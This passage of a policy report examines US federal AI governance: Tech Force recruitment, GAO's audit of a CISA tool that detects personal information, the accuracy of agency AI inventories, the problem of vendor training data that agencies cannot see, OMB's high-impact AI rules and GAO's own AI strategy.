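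In December 2025 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) offered 100 internships to CyberCorps scholars (Route Fifty, *CISA opens 100 applications for CyberCorps students*, 2025). It later cancelled their summer internships because of a lapse in funding for its parent department, the Department of Homeland Security (CyberScoop, *CISA cancels summer internships for cyber scholarship students amid DHS funding lapse*). The administration has also been steering CyberCorps towards AI, which has dismayed some students who had signed up for cybersecurity.

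By 2026, the administration was describing the problem much as Ariga had. OPM's director, Scott Kupor, told graduates of the Digital Corps that July, "This government has starved for talent" (Robles, 2026, *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet*). Kupor was recruiting through shared job postings and technology fellowships, which the Biden administration had also used (Newhouse, 2026, *After year of pushing employees out, OPM embraces familiar recruiting playbook*).

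The largest new effort is the US Tech Force, which began in December 2025 and places technologists early in their careers in agencies for two years. Its goal was 1,000 people in the first cohort. FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026) gives the progress so far:

| Date in 2026 | Tech Force recruits |
|---|---|
| May | About 200 hired, of whom 10 had started work |
| June | About 60 at work |
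| 17 November | About 500 at work |

Kupor said in November that the programme was "going really well", and an OPM spokesperson promised it would reach its goal. The pace has improved since June, but officials have blamed the delays on problems like those the roundtable heard about in 2021. Dawn Zimmer, the Energy Department's chief information officer, said that onboarding recruits still took too long. Pete Waterman, who directs the federal programme for approving cloud services, wrote in a post that the legal preference for veterans had made Tech Force hiring difficult. His agency temporarily placed him on leave after the post.

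Five hundred engineers are a useful addition, and more than six times the number of new scholars in the Defense Department's 2025 cohort. But the figure counts arrivals and not departures, so it does not show whether the government has more technologists now than when Ariga testified. It also does not show how many of the 500 work on AI, let alone on documenting and monitoring it, and it leaves out the lawyers and subject specialists Ariga wanted involved in developing AI systems.

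Most of the new recruits are also junior. In August 2026, OPM told agencies to make technology recruitment central to their staffing plans and set a goal that at least 33 percent of outside hires be early in their careers (Newhouse, 2026, *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center*). The government has good reason to want younger staff, but the roundtable participants had asked for people who could lead projects, and junior engineers need experienced colleagues to learn from.

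A House bill would let technology fellows move into permanent jobs more quickly. Its sponsor wants to "open the door" to longer service, according to *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs* (Newhouse, 2026). The first Tech Force recruits will finish their two years in spring 2028, so Congress would have to pass the bill by then for them to benefit.

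## What did audits find when agencies were measured against the framework?

GAO first measured an agency against the framework in an audit published in February 2024. The auditors applied 11 of the framework's 31 practices to a Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tool that looks for personal information in reports of cyber threats. GAO's broader reviews of federal AI instead checked whether agencies followed laws and White House rules, so this small audit is the best evidence of how the framework works in practice.

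### The Homeland Security tool

CISA, the cybersecurity agency within DHS, runs Automated Indicator Sharing, a system that companies and governments use to warn each other about cyber threats in real time. The warnings sometimes include personally identifiable information (PII) unrelated to the threat, such as names, email addresses or Social Security numbers. A component called Automated PII Detection flags possible cases, and analysts decide what to remove.

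GAO's audit ran from September 2022 to February 2024, so it was already under way when Ariga testified. GAO addressed the report to Peters and Paul. The auditors chose practices that covered all four principles, suited the early stages of adopting AI and were highly relevant to the tool. They rated CISA on each practice by how many of the framework's questions it could show it had addressed. The ratings were "fully implemented" for all or nearly all of the questions, "mostly" for most, "partially" for at least some, "minimally" for at least one, and "not implemented" for none.

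| Practice | Rating | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Clear goals | Mostly | CISA measured accuracy but not speed, though both were goals |
| 1.2 Roles and responsibilities | Partially | Written roles were general and covered only one of the offices involved |
| 1.5 Stakeholder involvement | Fully | CISA had consulted other departments, companies and civil liberties groups |
| 1.7 Specifications | Fully | Documents set out the technical requirements and tied them to the goals |
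| 1.8 Compliance | Fully | CISA had identified the relevant laws and reviewed changes to the system |
| 2.1 Sources | Not | No record of the data used to develop the tool |
| 2.2 Reliability | Not | No record that anyone had assessed those data |
| 3.1 Component documentation | Mostly | CISA had compared several products but could not show how it optimised its choice |
| 3.5 System documentation | Minimally | No record of performance tests before deployment |
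| 3.9 Human supervision | Fully | Analysts had written procedures for reviewing what the tool flagged |
| 4.1 Monitoring plan | Partially | The plan covered the wider sharing system but not the tool |

CISA fully implemented four practices, partly implemented five, and implemented neither of the two data practices. Officials thought the developers might have used made-up names, email addresses and Social Security numbers, but the people involved were no longer available and CISA kept such records for only three years. The officials considered the data adequate, though they knew of no assessment of its reliability.

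"Not implemented" here means that CISA produced no evidence. Somebody may have checked the data carefully when work on the tool began in 2015, six years before GAO published the framework, but an auditor cannot count a check that nobody can describe. The case supports Ariga's point that agencies need to know early what auditors will ask for.

CISA also provided little evidence of testing. It supplied five test reports and seven records of changes, but most concerned the wider sharing system, and only two reports related to the tool. One covered the human review function, and the other described tests that CISA ran after the current version was in use. CISA sent screenshots in which the system ran faster with more memory, but GAO could not verify that they came from an effort to optimise the tool.

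A senior DHS technology official replied that the department's existing processes had not required this much documentation and that the tool was older than federal guidance on AI. This excuse is fair for 2015 but weaker for later years, because CISA was still changing the tool in May 2022, and DHS had told its agencies in its 2020 AI strategy to keep validating their systems.

The audit contains little information about how well the tool works. GAO left out the practices on assessing performance and on drift, although the tool was several years old. It also left out the practice on data security and privacy, which is odd for a tool meant to protect privacy, though the compliance practice partly overlapped with it.

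GAO gave CISA full marks for human supervision because CISA had considered how much human involvement was appropriate and written procedures for it. At first, CISA staff reviewed every submission that might contain personal information. When the volume became too great, CISA changed the rules so that only submissions with more than one type of personal information would go to an analyst. GAO published no figure for how much personal information now gets through, which is needed to judge whether the new rule is a good one.

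The ratings also involve a good deal of judgement. An agency that has addressed "at least some" of the questions has also addressed "at least one", so two auditors could easily disagree about whether it had partially or minimally implemented a practice.

### The inventory entry that was not AI

GAO had planned to audit the two cybersecurity tools among the 21 uses of AI in DHS's 2022 inventory. The second, Automated Scoring and Feedback, rates how much confidence to place in a submitted warning. In July 2023, after a series of interviews and document requests, CISA staff told the auditors that it was not AI, and GAO dropped it from that part of the audit.

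DHS's technology office had reviewed 79 proposed entries before publishing the 21, but it relied on the agencies within DHS to decide what counted as AI. Its officials defended the entry, saying the tool met the broad definition in the 2020 executive order. The CISA staff who disagreed did not know how to get an entry removed, and the tool was still on the public list that November.

GAO concluded that the inventory was inaccurate. The definition is broad enough that the technology office may have had a point, but DHS could hardly manage its AI well while two of its offices disagreed about which systems were AI. The episode also showed that when auditors work from inventories, an agency can shrink an audit by reclassifying a system. Another agency might do this in bad faith, although nothing suggests that CISA did.

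### What happened to the recommendations

GAO made eight recommendations. In one, it asked DHS's chief technology officer to verify inventory entries. In the other seven, it asked CISA's director to measure progress towards all of the tool's goals, define roles, document the data's sources, assess their reliability, and write down how CISA optimises, tests and monitors the tool. DHS agreed to all eight, and GAO's status page now lists every one as implemented, based on evidence dated between September 2024 and January 2025.

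Some of the changes are clearly useful. Each month, CISA's analysts now check a dashboard that shows the number of detections, the rate of false detections and the time from detection to sharing. Each agency within DHS has an inventory manager who must consult technical staff before adding a system.

The two data recommendations are less convincing successes. GAO had asked CISA to document the data "used to develop" the tool. According to GAO, CISA's document describes how outside partners send warnings in a format the tool can read. Those are the data the tool processes today, and GAO does not mention CISA recovering the lost development data. To address reliability, CISA supplied an assessment of the tool's results and tests on sample names and numbers in various formats. This was probably the best CISA could do once the records were gone, but GAO accepted evidence of how the tool performs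 in place of evidence of how its developers built it.

### The government-wide review of December 2023

Two months before the DHS audit, GAO published a much wider review that tested compliance with legal and policy requirements rather than with the framework. The auditors took 18 requirements from one law, two executive orders and an OMB memo. Six applied to agencies with government-wide duties, such as OMB, and 12 applied to individual agencies managing their own AI.

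Twenty of the 23 civilian agencies reviewed reported about 1,200 current and planned uses of AI, including analysing drone photographs and choosing scientific specimens for planetary rovers to examine. Agencies said only about 200 of these were already in use. Five inventories were complete, and the other 15 had missing or inaccurate data. Of the 23 agencies, ten met all the requirements that applied to them individually, 12 met some, and one was exempt.

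GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies and counted only four as implemented by July 2025. An earlier list shows that agencies had completed the same four by the summer of 2024, so no more were completed over the following year, even though Agriculture, Energy and NASA had all expected to correct their inventories by December 2024. One of the four is also dubious. GAO had asked OMB for a public timetable for its AI guidance and accepted President Biden's October 2023 executive order as meeting that request, but President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

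The list does show some progress on the hiring forecast Ho had called overdue. By May 2024, OPM had estimated the number of federal AI jobs and forecast future numbers, but it still had not created the job category Parker wanted.

Agencies did much better on a different set of requirements. In September 2024, GAO reported that they had fully implemented all 13 of the AI management and staffing requirements it selected from Biden's executive order. Those requirements were due by the end of March 2024.

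DHS carried out all eight recommendations based on a voluntary framework, while agencies carried out only four of 35 based on binding requirements. In these cases, whether a standard is binding seems to matter less than whether the request is specific and somebody keeps checking. The DHS recommendations mostly called for one official to provide particular documents about one tool. Many of the 35 required a whole department to collect information from its offices under instructions that kept changing. Transportation, for instance, sent GAO a new inventory in May 2024, but had prepared it under the previous year's instructions.

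### Models whose training data an agency cannot see

The DHS tool was small and built for one purpose. Agencies have since turned to generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. In July 2025, GAO reported that AI uses at 11 agencies rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024, and that generative AI uses rose from 32 to 282. GAO had chosen agencies that already reported using generative AI, so growth elsewhere may have been slower. More than half of the 282 generative uses were still being planned, bought or developed.

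AI uses at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) grew fastest, from a low base of 40 to 229. Harris (2025), a GAO director for information technology, recommended the framework to VA in *Veterans Affairs*, testimony to a House subcommittee, but did not report any audit against it. VA had still not corrected its inventory as GAO had asked in 2023, so these counts are uncertain.

Harris warned that AI is hard to oversee because the data it uses "are not always visible". This makes the framework's practices on development data (2.1 to 2.5) hard to follow. A department that buys access to a commercial chatbot cannot list the sources of the text the company trained it on, check their reliability or explain how the company selected them. If it asks for a description, it may get only a summary that an auditor cannot check. The department is in a worse position than CISA, which could not document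 the data behind its own modest tool.

The rest of the framework is easier to apply. An agency can control the data used in operation (2.6 to 2.8), such as the case files staff give a chatbot. It can also test the model on its own tasks, as the performance practices require. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a review of 13 purchases at four agencies, describes how GSA runs a set of performance tests on leading models for its government-wide chatbot service, partly to see whether new versions justify higher prices.

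Training data matters even when a system is tested well. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) bought a system that used aerial images to find buildings damaged in disasters. Its officials noticed that the model had trouble distinguishing types of dwelling, and they expected errors in regions unlike those in its training images. Someone who knows where the training images came from can predict such errors and test for them before a hurricane.

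So an agency that buys a general-purpose model can only partly meet the data practices. An auditor who applied the DHS scale strictly would have to rate the sources practice "not implemented" for most chatbots, which would be accurate but wouldn't help anyone choose between them. GAO's acceptance of CISA's test results suggests a more practical approach. The auditor could record that the training data are unknown, then check whether the agency's tests are thorough enough for the risk. That seems reasonable for a chatbot that summarises meetings, but an agency should have to show much more for a model that helps decide who receives benefits, and might do better to buy a different model.

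Agencies have often failed to use their contracts to protect themselves. GAO found that some vendors had added unrequested AI to products. GSA, for example, bought software for tracking building maintenance that came with an extra chatbot. An agency whose contract lacks AI terms runs a greater risk of unexpected costs and model drift. On another FEMA purchase, officials used an existing contract to save time and then could not require the vendor to test the product after the award. The damage-mapping team had not secured the data rights it needed to share the model's outputs with state partners.

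Some teams learned from experience. Officials on Maven, a military programme that looks for potential targets in satellite and other imagery, found that their early contracts were too vague to hold vendors to account, and added performance requirements to later ones. But agencies rarely passed such lessons on. VA retired a tool that searched veterans' survey answers for signs of suicidal thoughts because it did not improve enough on existing tools to justify its cost. VA kept no record of the lessons, although it had several other AI projects on suicide prevention.

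GAO asked the four agencies to collect lessons systematically and share them through a GSA website, and all four agreed. GAO still listed its recommendation to the Defense Department as open in July 2026. The 13 purchases are not a representative sample, and GAO compared them with OMB's purchasing rules, not with its own framework.

### OMB's binding rules

When Ariga testified, OMB had not yet issued the guidance on using AI that Congress had required. It issued a memo on managing AI in March 2024 and another on buying it that September. Trump ordered revisions after taking office, and OMB replaced both memos in April 2025.

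The 2025 rules are strictest for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on matters such as civil rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency must complete an impact assessment and adopt minimum practices for managing risk. Its chief AI officer can waive a practice after a written risk assessment. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, and the agency must publish a summary.

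A benefits algorithm like Idaho's would almost certainly count as high-impact if a federal agency ran it. The framework asks for more detail about such a system than OMB does, but OMB can order an agency to comply. The weak point in OMB's approach is that each agency decides which of its own systems are high-impact. Given the confusion at DHS over which tools were AI at all, auditors should check those decisions first.

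OMB's purchasing memo comes closer to solving the problem of hidden training data. It requires contract terms on ownership and the use of government data, and encourages agencies to test products before buying them. For independent evaluations, agencies should use test data that the vendor cannot see and that resemble the data the system will process in use. This prevents a vendor from tuning its product to the test, but it does not show the agency what data the vendor used to train the model.

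Political priorities also affect the binding rules more than they affect the framework. In July 2025 Trump ordered that AI models the government buys prioritise truthfulness and "ideological neutrality", and gave OMB until 20 November to explain how agencies should write this into contracts. In 2026 GAO found that OMB's guidance did not fully address privacy risks and challenges that experts had identified. GAO made two recommendations to OMB, which did not comment on the draft report. By law, OMB must update its guidance again by April 2027 and every two years after that until 2037.

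GAO's framework has changed much less. Harris presented the same four principles and 31 practices to Congress in September 2025, and GAO was still citing the June 2021 edition in August 2026. A stable standard helps an agency that must keep records for years, but GAO has not revised this one to address models bought from outside and trained on unknown data. Few agencies seem to rely on the framework by choice. Of the 12 agencies in GAO's generative AI report, only OPM and Energy reported using it to guide their policies.

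### GAO's own AI

GAO published its first AI use case in early 2024, around the time Ariga testified to the House about its AI projects. Its website now has a list dated March 2026. GAO does not have to follow OMB's rules for executive agencies, so its own framework is the natural standard for judging it.

In its *AI Strategy*, published in August 2026, GAO promises to meet "the same high standards by which we hold audited agencies". It rates itself on five pillars, using a scale from "foundational" through "developing" to "advanced". Four pillars are rated "developing", namely governance, workforce, monitoring and choosing uses that serve its mission. The fifth, data and infrastructure, is rated "foundational", which means exploratory and at an early stage.

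The low rating for data is notable because, five years after telling other agencies to document their data sources, GAO had no agency-wide system for doing so itself. Individual GAO projects may well have kept such records already. GAO plans to create a framework that will require each of its AI projects to document where its data came from and what was done to them. This requirement is close to practice 2.1, which GAO published in 2021 and CISA failed in 2024. GAO also still needed a process for tracking what its AI projects cost and achieve.

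GAO deserves some credit for publishing these ratings, since it could easily have described its progress more flatteringly. But the ratings are a self-assessment, and GAO does not plan to have metrics for the five pillars until its 2027 update. The strategy also sensibly requires staff to review AI-generated material before using it in an audit, check it against verifiable sources and disclose its use.
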